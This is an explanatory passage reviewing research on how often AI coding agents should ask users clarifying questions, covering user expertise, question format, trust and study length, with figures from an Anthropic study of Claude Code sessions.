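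Expertise probably affects which questions people can answer as well as how many they want. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This suggests that a typical user would rather be asked "Should the report cover refunds?" than "Which library should I use?" But people may leave technical decisions to the agent because the agent makes those decisions without asking, so this split is only indirect evidence of what people want.

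The same study used a model to rate each user's knowledge of the task. The agent took about five actions per message from a novice and about twelve per message from an expert. Experts may need fewer questions because they give clearer instructions. Novices leave more unsaid but may not know the answers when asked. Novices abandoned 19% of their sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Whether better questions would have kept novices going is untested.

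The effort of answering also depends on the form of the question. A choice between two options is easy if one fits, but it can push people toward an option they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Zheng and colleagues used only two-option questions, so their low effort ratings may not apply to open questions or long lists of options. Pranav and colleagues found that fewer questions can mean more reading, which is another reason to measure effort directly.

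Researchers have mostly studied whether questions make people trust an assistant more, and less often whether people who already trust an agent want it to ask less. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so it is hard to attribute the automatic approvals to trust alone. Researchers could test whether trust makes people want fewer questions by varying an agent's known record of success and letting people choose how often it asks.

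Most of the experiments are also short. Zheng and colleagues' participants took a median of 17 minutes and answered six questions in total. Someone who uses an agent all day may tire of questions that seemed thoughtful at first, or may learn which ones prevent mistakes. No known published study varies how often an agent asks over several weeks of people's own work and measures both their satisfaction and the mistakes that remain.
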